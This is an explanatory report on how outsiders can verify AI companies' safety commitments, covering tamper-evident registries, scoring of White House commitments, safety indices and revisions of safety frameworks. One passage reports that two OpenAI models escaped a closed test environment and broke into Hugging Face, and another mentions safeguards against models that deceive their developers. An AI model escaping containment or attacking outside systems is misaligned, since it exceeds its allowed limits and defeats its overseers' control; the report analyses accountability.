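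The servers that collect the hashes cannot forge a timestamp, because the proof depends on Bitcoin. They can go offline, however, so it is safer to download the completed proof once Bitcoin has confirmed it, which takes a few hours. Todd has also used the service to timestamp 750 million Internet Archive files, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. If the archive or an intruder later altered one of those files, its hash would no longer match the timestamped one. Readers can therefore detect later changes to those files without having to trust the archive, but the timestamps don't cover files added since or show that a file was correct when Todd stamped it.

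### Eight frameworks in one tree

OpenTimestamps can combine many hashes into one by arranging them in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. Suppose a registry holds the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia and OpenAI. It hashes each document to get h1 to h8, in that order. It then joins h1 and h2 end to end and hashes the result to get h12, does the same with the other pairs, and continues upwards until one hash, the root, remains.

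```
                     root
                /            \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
        h12     h34        h56     h78
       /  \    /  \       /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The registry needs to timestamp only the root, because changing a word in any of the eight documents would change the root. Now suppose a sceptic has the timestamped root and a copy of Meta's framework, and wants to know whether that exact text was in the registry. She computes h5 from the document herself. The registry gives her three more hashes, h6, h78 and h1234, and she does the rest, where H means "join these and hash the result":

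- h56 = H(h5, h6)
- h5678 = H(h56, h78)
- root = H(h1234, h5678)

If her result equals the timestamped root, the document was in the tree. She does not need to see the other seven frameworks, because h6 covers one of them, h78 covers two and h1234 covers four. A registry that wanted to pass off an altered version of Meta's framework would have to supply hashes leading from the wrong h5 to the same root. That would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do.

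Every additional hash in the proof doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 documents, and twenty are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Proving that one document belongs to a collection of a million therefore takes about twenty hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

### Logs that only grow

A registry of commitments also has to accept new entries, and readers need some assurance that it does not rewrite the old ones. Engineers solved a similar problem for web certificates, the small files that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. An organisation that issues certificates can give one to an impostor, by mistake or otherwise. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013, RFC 6962) described public logs in which website owners could spot such certificates, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and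 Stradling, RFC 9162) later revised the design.

The logs use Merkle trees much like the one above. Suppose the registry had started with only the first four frameworks, so that its root was h1234, and had then added the other four. To prove that it left the first four unchanged, it only has to publish h5678, which is called a consistency proof. A reader who kept the old root joins it with h5678, hashes the result and gets the new root. If the registry had replaced Cohere's framework, the reader's result would not match the new root. The proof takes more hashes when the old tree does not form one complete half of the new one, but the number grows only by about one each time the log doubles in size.

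A certificate log also issues a signed receipt for each submission it accepts. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence against the log. Monitors, which anyone can run, download new entries and look for certificates that should not exist.

Laurie and colleagues observe that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so it would work for safety frameworks. But developers would lack the incentive that certificate issuers have. Issuers submit certificates because browsers are expected to reject unlogged ones, whereas nobody rejects an AI model because its developer failed to log a framework. A government or a large customer could create a similar incentive by recognising only logged versions as official.

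The operator of an append-only log can also cheat by keeping two trees, showing regulators one that contains a strict framework and everyone else one that contains a lax framework. Each tree passes its own consistency proofs, so a reader who sees only one tree will find nothing wrong. Laurie and colleagues admit this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address it.

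Readers can detect this by comparing roots. Two honest readers of a log with the same number of entries should have the same root, and if they do not, the operator has shown them different contents. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a draft called CT Gossip for detecting such conflicts. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025) has a similar aim for encrypted messaging, where users need to know that they all see the same public keys. A small registry of AI commitments could simply post each new root in a few places it does not control and tell readers where to look. Putting the root in Bitcoin would not be enough without such instructions, because a dishonest operator could put two conflicting roots there.

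### What a valid timestamp leaves open

The methods differ in whom the reader has to trust and in whether they show that the public could read the text. None of them is evidence that the company kept its promise.

| Method | Whom or what the reader must trust | How exact the date is | Was the text public? | Could other versions be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date printed on the page | The company | To the day, if honest | Only when the reader sees it | Yes |
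| Wayback capture | The archive | To the moment of capture | Yes | Yes, between captures |
| Signed token (RFC 3161) | The timestamping authority | About a second | Not shown | Yes |
| Hash in Bitcoin | The Bitcoin network | Two or three hours | Not shown | Yes |
| Append-only log | The log, unless readers compare roots | Depends on the log | Yes, if the log shows the full text | Yes, if nobody submitted them |

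The last column matters most when a company wants to deceive. In January, the company could write ten versions of its framework, each with a different threshold for halting a release, and timestamp all ten without publishing any. In December, after releasing a risky model, it could produce a version whose threshold the model had not crossed. The timestamp would be valid because that document did exist in January. Todd makes the same point about chat records. Someone who knew in advance which statement would matter could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the conversation.

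Signed tokens make this kind of selective disclosure easy. The authority does not know what the ten files contain, and its tokens do not name the applicant, so nobody could find the company's other nine by searching the tokens, even with a stronger hash or a more exact clock.

A registry can solve this by accepting only versions that the company published under its own name at the time. A private draft from January would then not count in December, however good its timestamp. A company that has to keep a document confidential could instead enter its hash in a public log, under its name and with a version number. It could still log ten hashes and later reveal only one document, but anyone could see that there were nine others and ask for them.

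For the same reason, a registry cannot use a Merkle tree to prove that it is complete. The tree of eight frameworks proves that Meta's document was in the registry. It doesn't show whether the registry overlooked a ninth company's framework, or whether Meta published a revision on its website and never submitted it. To find such omissions, somebody has to check the companies' websites.

### How often anyone disputes the date or wording

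How useful timestamps are for AI commitments depends on how often people disagree about when a company made a promise or what words it used. Nobody seems to have counted these disagreements. The disputes over who kept the Seoul promise, including the one about xAI's draft, have mostly been about meaning, and a better timestamp would not have settled them. It also would not settle what "intend" binds companies to in the White House commitments.

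Exact dates and wording could still matter in some cases. A critic of something Anthropic did in mid-April 2026 would need a more precise record than METR's monthly dates, and a critic could easily quote the wrong one of the two White House texts against a company. An ordinary archive of dated copies would solve both problems without a blockchain or Merkle tree.

The apparent shortage of such disputes is also weak evidence that companies' dates and texts are reliable. If nobody saved the earlier version of a page, nobody notices a silent edit, so no dispute arises. Where copies exist, a company gains little by denying what it wrote, so the archives may be preventing some disputes. Saving a page and publishing its hash costs almost nothing, so these reasons alone make it worth doing. Elaborate logs are harder to justify while so little depends on the exact text. That would change if courts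 began to award money according to which version was in force, as in the auction case, where $142,000 depended on the terms of a web page that was no longer on the auctioneer's site.

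## How outsiders check whether a commitment was kept

Outsiders who have the exact text and date of a promise still have to decide whether the company kept it. This can take judgement even when the company promised only to publish a document. METR noted in its list of Seoul signatories that Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", but it is not obvious that a document about AI running on people's own devices is what the signatories promised. Most commitments are harder to check than this one, because they concern what happens inside the company.

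### From a sentence to a score

In the most thorough check so far, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on what each had disclosed by 31 December 2024. The text of the commitments contains few specifics to score against. In one sentence, for example, companies promise in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams, advance research on AI safety, advance privacy and protect children.

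Wang and colleagues first split the eight White House commitments into thirty indicators, yes-or-no questions that each cover one phrase of the original. One sentence became four indicators. The researchers then decided what would count as a yes. For the indicator on trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team explicitly, and its documents had to indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The White House text contains none of these requirements. The researchers developed the criteria as they went along, partly by noticing where scorers disagreed.

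The scorers accepted only evidence that the companies had deliberately published, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. This treats companies alike, since each controls its own score by deciding what to publish, but it also means that if a newspaper had exposed a company's broken promise, that company's score would not have dropped.

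Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents, then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each pairing of company and indicator. They themselves checked the pages it returned. Two authors independently scored all 480 pairs, with a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

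Finally, they published a reason for every score, so readers can challenge scores they doubt. Some of the reasons are hard to reconcile. OpenAI got no point for reporting its model's limitations, because its system card discussed safety challenges without describing the limitations comprehensively. Google got the point for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere got it for stating which languages its model supports. A reader who thinks this is unfair to OpenAI can add the point and recalculate.

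### Apple's score, worked by hand

Each indicator is worth one point, so anyone can reproduce a company's score from the published tables. Apple's is the quickest to check.

| Commitment | Indicators | Apple's points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 0 | |
| Information sharing | 4 | 1 | Joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 0 | |
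| Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities | 2 | 0 | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 0 | |
| Public reporting | 7 | 1 | Reporting what its models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 2 | Work on AI safety and on privacy |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | |
| Total | 30 | 4 | |

Apple's four points out of thirty give it a score of 13.3 per cent. This method counts every indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, has more than three times the weight of the commitment to reward people who report vulnerabilities, which has two. Someone who thinks all eight commitments matter equally could average the percentages for each commitment instead. Apple's score would then be (0 + 25 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 14.3 + 50 + 0) / 8, or about 11 per cent. Apple is last either way, but the choice of method reverses the order of Google and Microsoft. Google leads by 77 to 73 per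 cent under the first method, and Microsoft leads by 74 to 72 under the second.

Several of Apple's zeros reflect strict scoring. Apple described manual and automated red-teaming of its models, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it did not say in its technical report which risks the exercises covered. It got no point for labelling AI-generated images because it had only said that it intended to label them, and the researchers wanted evidence that it had done so. They also gave it no point for reporting safety evaluations, even though the reason they recorded was that Apple does report them, including how its models respond to adversarial prompts. Cohere, IBM and Nvidia lost the same point because their evaluations did not cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, so the researchers presumably held Apple to the same standard without recording it. Apple signed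 in July 2024, five months before the cut-off, whereas every other company had more than fifteen months.

### The results for all sixteen companies

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. The mean was 53.3 per cent, based on the detailed table, where the points add up to 256 out of 480. Different versions of Wang and colleagues' abstract give it as 52, 53 or 54 per cent. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

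The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where their average score is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the body of the paper. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. The detailed table gives Palantir all three points by default. The sixteen companies have 11 out of a possible 48 points (22.9 per cent) with those three points included, and 8 (16.7 per cent) without them.

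Default points had a larger effect on scores for the commitment to mark AI-generated content. Fourteen companies got full marks for it, many of them because their main models do not generate sound or images. Seven of Palantir's 14 points overall were for commitments that did not apply to it. One could reasonably leave such indicators out of a company's total, which would lower Palantir's score from 47 per cent to 30 per cent (7 points out of 23).

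Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership of the forum was enough to earn two of the thirty points, but this explains at most 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap. The members include the largest and best-known developers, which probably publish more about their models anyway.

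### Why a zero is not a broken promise

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence good enough to earn the point, not that they found the company had broken its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company may have an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights, and good security reasons for not describing it, yet get the same zero as a company with no programme. The researchers may also have missed some documents, since companies often take old pages down or bury them deep in their websites.

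A point also does not prove that a company kept its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the White House text gave them no basis for weighing one against the other.

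The mean of 53 per cent therefore shows that the public could find some evidence for about half of what the companies had promised, on a reading of the text that was strict in some places and lenient in others. It does not show that the companies broke the other 47 per cent of their promises. The finding is still useful because a forum outside the companies would start with much the same evidence.

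Outsiders can also ask the companies directly. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review did this a year after the first signatures, and six of the seven original signatories replied. Asking can reveal conduct that a company has never published, but the answers are the company's own claims, and companies tend to rate themselves generously. For example, Salesforce counted its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws, towards its commitment on AI vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

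### Grades and counts that measure something else

Other organisations have published grades and counts that look comparable to these scores, though they measure different things.

The Midas Project's grades for the Seoul signatories come closest to an outside check on whether companies kept a commitment. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F, according to the press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy. The project had found that six companies fulfilled every component of the promise, so even complete fulfilment earned no more than a B-. The grades may also reflect the quality of each policy, since the project considered the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. If so, a company could have kept its promise to publish a framework and still received a mediocre grade for what it published.

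The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts grade the subjects they know best and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't rework a company's grade as they can Apple's score. Only one indicator concerns the Seoul commitments. Some others cover actions a company can decline to take without breaking a commitment, such as completing the institute's own survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

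Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted safety disclosures instead of grading companies. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, The Indian Express reported. It looked for specific safety results for a named model, such as tests of how easily users could get around its safeguards, and did not count general statements that a developer had tested a model. Only 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, had such a result, and nine of those had one available at or before launch.

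These figures are very low, but they are weak evidence of broken promises. Of the nine developers, only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for a safety framework, not test results on every model. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities either. The developers may also have run tests privately. And since 857 releases is about 95 per company, the total probably includes many minor variants that few developers would test and report on separately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count alone cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less per release. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which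 is stronger evidence of limited disclosure.

| Assessment | What it measures | Evidence up to | Who or what it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of action on the White House commitments | 31 December 2024 | 16 signatories | Mean of 53%, OpenAI highest at 83% |
| The Midas Project | Fulfilment of the Seoul promise and quality of the policies | February 2025 | 16 signatories | Anthropic highest with B-, six Fs |
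| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of overall safety practices | 3 June 2026 | 9 developers | Anthropic highest with C+, three Fs |
| SemiAnalysis | Published safety results for particular models | 15 September 2026 | 857 releases by 9 Chinese developers | 31 releases, or 3.6% |

The rankings disagree most visibly about first place. OpenAI leads Anthropic in the study by Wang and colleagues, while Anthropic leads OpenAI in the other two rankings. OpenAI's lead in the study is a single point, and it depends on the eighth commitment, to help address society's greatest challenges. OpenAI got two points there, one for a project on cancer patients' access to treatment and one for training teachers, while Anthropic got none. Few people who ask which company is safer have such projects in mind. Without that commitment, Anthropic leads by 24 points to 23, out of 27. This is a simpler explanation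 for the disagreement than changes in practice during the seventeen months between the study and the index.

The index also conflicts with METR's list on lower-ranked companies. It places Z.ai above xAI, although xAI has published a safety framework and Z.ai has not. METR's list, which records only whether a framework exists, would put xAI ahead. A critic of either company could accurately cite whichever source makes it look worse. A registry should therefore never print a grade without stating what it measures.

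### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

Some promises take effect only when a model becomes dangerous enough, so outsiders also have to establish whether it has. For example, in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

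In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that several safety experts thought the models had probably reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can independently find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

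Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that on a plain reading the models met the definition, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he saw how OpenAI could disagree. The first part of the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

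The second part of the definition is also hard for an outsider to apply, because it requires knowing how well Hugging Face had defended itself, whether the attack was really new and how general the models' instructions were. The public did not know the instructions, though OpenAI presumably did. The definition also concerns what a model can do, and one incident is limited evidence of that, since breaking into one company does not show that a model could break into many.

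Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. When Nolan asked the company specific questions about the level, a spokesperson did not answer them but promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in a post called *Path to Astra*, and two days later it began a limited release.

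If Astra was the first model to reach the level, OpenAI presumably does not think that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it in July. OpenAI's view of the unreleased model at that time is less clear. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but outsiders could not easily tell whether this was the halt that the framework requires or a separate precaution. Even if the trigger were clear, they would have trouble judging when the halt should end, because OpenAI itself specifies the safeguards that end it.

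OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in February. Safety experts claimed that it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the lower "High" level for cyber risk, without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. Again, whether the company had kept its commitment depended on a capability that it had measured but its critics had not.

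*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as external accountability mechanisms. Thresholds like OpenAI's are poorly suited to that purpose unless the framework specifies which tests determine whether a threshold has been crossed and someone outside the company can see the results.

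### A commitment that someone could check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments. First, each commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show the company had met it. Second, it should suit the company's role, so that a firm without models is not asked to protect model weights. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse partly do this, since they give Meta and Microsoft different obligations. Third, the public should be able to verify the commitment, for example through a report six months later on what each company did. Wang and colleagues would particularly like such reports to make clear whether companies changed their behaviour or only described what they would have done anyway.

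Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, without endorsing Anthropic's view of its own compliance. The page makes checking easier, but the company still chooses the evidence and judges whether it kept its commitments.

Under the 2023 commitment on model weights, companies should keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" and limit access to people whose jobs require it. The text does not define "appropriately", set a deadline or name anyone to check compliance, and a better text would have to do all three. A registry entry for one part of the commitment, with an invented Company A and an invented auditor, Firm B, might look like this.

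| Field | Model entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | WH-2023-3, access to weights, version 1 |
| Who promises | Company A, for every model it has trained whose weights it has not released |
| Action | Only people on a written list can read or copy the weights. The list gives each person's reason for access, and the system records every attempt. |
| Deadline | 31 March 2027, and every six months after that |
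| Public evidence | A signed statement with the date of inspection, the models covered, the number of people on the list and the result of the test below |
| Confidential evidence | The list itself and the access records, which only the checker sees |
| Named checker | Firm B, which the registry selects and which does no other work for Company A |
| Test | Firm B picks 50 employees who are not on the list and has each try to open the weights |
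| Kept | Firm B publishes its statement by the deadline, and all 50 attempts fail |
| Broken | Any attempt succeeds, or the deadline passes without a statement |
| Changes | Company A announces any change 30 days ahead, and the registry keeps the old version |

The entry removes the ambiguity of the zeros in the study. Company A promises the inspection and the published statement as well as the security measure, so if the statement is missing on 1 April 2027, it has broken its promise, even if it protects the weights privately. Its security details stay confidential because only Firm B sees them. A company like Palantir would have no entry, which is more accurate than giving it full marks.

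The entry is also much narrower than the original commitment. Company A could pass the test with 3,000 names on its list, so the statement has to include the number. It could also pass and then lose its weights to a hacker who stole the password of someone on the list. Covering the whole commitment would take several entries, including one on detecting insider threats and another on outside attacks. Even then, a company might concentrate on what Firm B tests and neglect the rest. Vague wording does let critics object to any kind of carelessness, but the company can disagree with them, as the "Critical" dispute showed.

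A registry can ask Company A to adopt the precise version but cannot impose it. The company promised an appropriately secure environment, and it could fairly object if the registry recorded a breach of terms it had never accepted. If Company A declines, the entry should keep the original wording, give the date of the refusal and list the commitment as one that outsiders cannot check.

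## How companies change, weaken and replace published commitments

Companies can usually rewrite their published commitments, so a commitment that outsiders can check this month may be worded differently next month. Sometimes a company edits or removes a page without telling anyone, or publishes a weaker version and explains why. It can also leave a demanding document in place and write a separate, less demanding one that carries legal weight.

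### Edits that nobody announced

In early March 2025, Anthropic took down a web page that listed its White House commitments. The Midas Project noticed and publicised the removal. Anthropic then told reporters that it remained committed to the 2023 text and would add a section to its site showing where its work matched the commitments. Taking down the page did not cancel the promise, since other copies of the text and the list of signatories survived. Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as helping to satisfy the company's "Voluntary White House Commitments".

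OpenAI's April 2025 edit to its Preparedness Framework was more serious because it changed what the company had promised to do. The December 2023 version called for safety tests on copies of a model that OpenAI had trained further, or fine-tuned, to be as good as possible at a particular kind of misuse. Such tests show what an attacker might get out of a stolen model after training away its refusals. The new version no longer generally required them, and OpenAI's list of changes did not mention this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the omission, evidently by comparing the two versions, and criticised it publicly. OpenAI does not appear to have restored the requirement.

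An incomplete change log can be worse than none, because readers who trust it have no reason to compare the versions. Adler knew what to look for because he had worked on safety at OpenAI, but a deleted sentence that no former employee remembers could easily go unnoticed.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to stop if safety measures fell behind. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A model needed stronger safeguards if it crossed a threshold or if Anthropic could not show that it was safely below one. The next set of safeguards, called ASL-3, included security against theft by criminals and most other attackers. Anthropic promised that if a model in training required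 this security before the security was ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry measures, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay survives in an appendix, but only for a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It applies in two situations:

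- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

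Anthropic no longer promises any delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards. That may well be the most likely situation, and it is the one in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

Versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy both set a threshold for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for such a model, enough to stop a state from stealing its weights. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, log its critical development work and publish reports on its progress. Security against the strongest states is now a recommendation to the industry. Although Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4, the change replaced a promise to reach a level of security with a promise to do research.

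Version 3.0 has stricter rules for how Anthropic explains its decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, must approve the report. If Anthropic significantly redacts a report that covers a highly capable model, an external reviewer must publish an assessment. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and in February it said that none of its current models required a review.

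In Bovens's terms, Anthropic replaced a rule about its conduct with a duty to explain its conduct. This could improve accountability if the reviewers are independent and people read their reviews. But Anthropic could release a dangerous model and still comply fully if it explained the decision candidly.

### What the change log left out

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to record any differences between versions in a change log. The log's two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and directs readers to an announcement for a summary. The announcement (Anthropic, 2026) explains the new structure and the reasons for it at length but does not contain the word "pause". Several smaller changes appear in neither the log nor the announcement.

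| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | In the log or announcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training | Delay in two situations only | Partly |
| US government | Notify it when a model needs more than basic protections | No such promise | No |
| Possible breaches of the policy | "periodically release information" about internal reports | "may provide public notice" of serious, confirmed breaches | No |
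| Practice for emergencies | Run exercises, including for a pause in training | No such promise | No |
| Publishing a revision | "before any changes take effect" | "prior to or on its effective date" | No |
| Staff access to risk assessments | Redacted summaries for most staff | Unredacted reports for staff with regular clearance | No |
| Outside experts | Ask for their input | Public review of some reports | Yes |

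Four of the changes that Anthropic did not list weaken the policy. These are silent edits, even though Anthropic announced the revision as a whole. The change in staff access, also unlisted, strengthens the policy, so Anthropic was probably not choosing its omissions to hide bad news. Its staff may not have made a complete list after rewriting the whole document. Either way, a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic still promised to notify the government would have to compare the two versions.

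Anthropic issued four new versions of the policy in the 134 days after version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Version 3.4 still has the appendix on competitors.

### A separate framework for California

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Senate Bill 53 shortly before the law took effect, when it had not yet dropped its pledge to pause training. Gallagher reports that this framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, version 2.2, contained the words "we will pause training". The law required Anthropic to follow the framework but not to keep this detailed promise, although on Gallagher's account the framework demanded much less.

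Anthropic did not use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with the law, which made the February revision easier. The law's rules on revising frameworks would otherwise have applied when Anthropic withdrew the pledge to pause.

In version 3.0, Anthropic says it will use separate documents where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" what the policy covers. It points out, for example, that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while the law defines such terms with specific thresholds. This is a fair reason for having two documents, but it does not explain why the binding one should contain less. Gallagher thinks Anthropic was minimising its legal commitments. She writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, but her explanation is plausible because any company would hesitate to turn its most ambitious voluntary goals into legal duties, especially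 as a competitor with modest goals would face less legal risk.

### The July 2026 review

In the summer edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases citing what competitors do. Public radio stations carried WBUR's report on the study, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), on 7 July 2026.

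Of the nine companies in the index, five had published a safety framework, and four of those five have retreated from theirs. The fifth, xAI, has ignored a threshold. The remaining companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had published no framework.

The finding counts the companies that weakened or voided promises rather than the number of changes each made. It also groups the two actions together, although adding a condition to a promise is different from deleting it. None of the index's indicators specifically measures whether a company has weakened its promises, though the reviewers could add comments to their grades. The index is therefore good evidence that backing away from promises was common among the leading developers, but weaker evidence of how much each company changed.

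Retreating from their promises to pause had little effect on the companies' overall grades in the index. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades from the winter 2025 edition, Meta moved up one step and OpenAI moved down one. A company's promise to pause is only a small part of what the index measures, so a reader who followed only the grades would not have known about the retreat.

### Reasons for revising

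According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's staff had found that a model crossed a high threshold, the policy could have forced a very expensive slowdown while competitors carried on. He does not believe that the pressure led staff to make unreasonable judgements, but the same people had to judge the model and live with the consequences.

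A strict promise to pause can therefore distort the evidence used to decide whether a pause is required. This is a good reason to change the policy, though perhaps not to drop the pause. If the danger is that Anthropic will misjudge its own models under pressure, it could keep the rule and have someone outside the company judge them.

Anthropic revised its commitment openly, which gave critics a text to examine, but in the same month Google may have avoided a commitment without revising it. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the mode ran on the older model, so that model's evaluations applied, and later added that it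 had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If she is right, Google avoided its rule by describing a new model as an old one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, justified the change by telling *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in version 3.0 that if one careful developer paused and the others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this had not yet happened. The argument has some force, since a pause by Anthropic would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous model. But Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote the first version in 2023, and it could have made the promise conditional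 then, though a conditional promise would probably have impressed people less.

Conditional promises are also weaker than they sound. Suppose two companies each promise to use strong safeguards if the other does. A company breaks its promise only if the other uses strong safeguards and it does not, so both keep their word even if neither uses them. The Future of Life Institute found a similar problem in recent statements by leading developers that they would support a pause. Each statement depends on several companies in different countries stopping at once, none of the companies offers to stop first, and nobody has defined what would start or end a pause.

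The strongest argument for letting companies revise their commitments is that people learn from experience. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests after every three months' worth of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it changed this to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic described a harder case in its February 2026 announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

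This is a good reason to change the tests, but not to drop the duty to pause. Version 2.2 already handled uncertainty by treating a model as over the threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise, and Anthropic says it followed this rule in unclear cases. It objects that an unclear result does not persuade governments or competitors to act, which leaves Anthropic to bear the burden alone. It adds that one company may be unable to meet the highest security standards, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". The case for ending the pledge therefore rests more on this burden and on feasibility than on new knowledge about the risk.

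### Was the promise ever a constraint?

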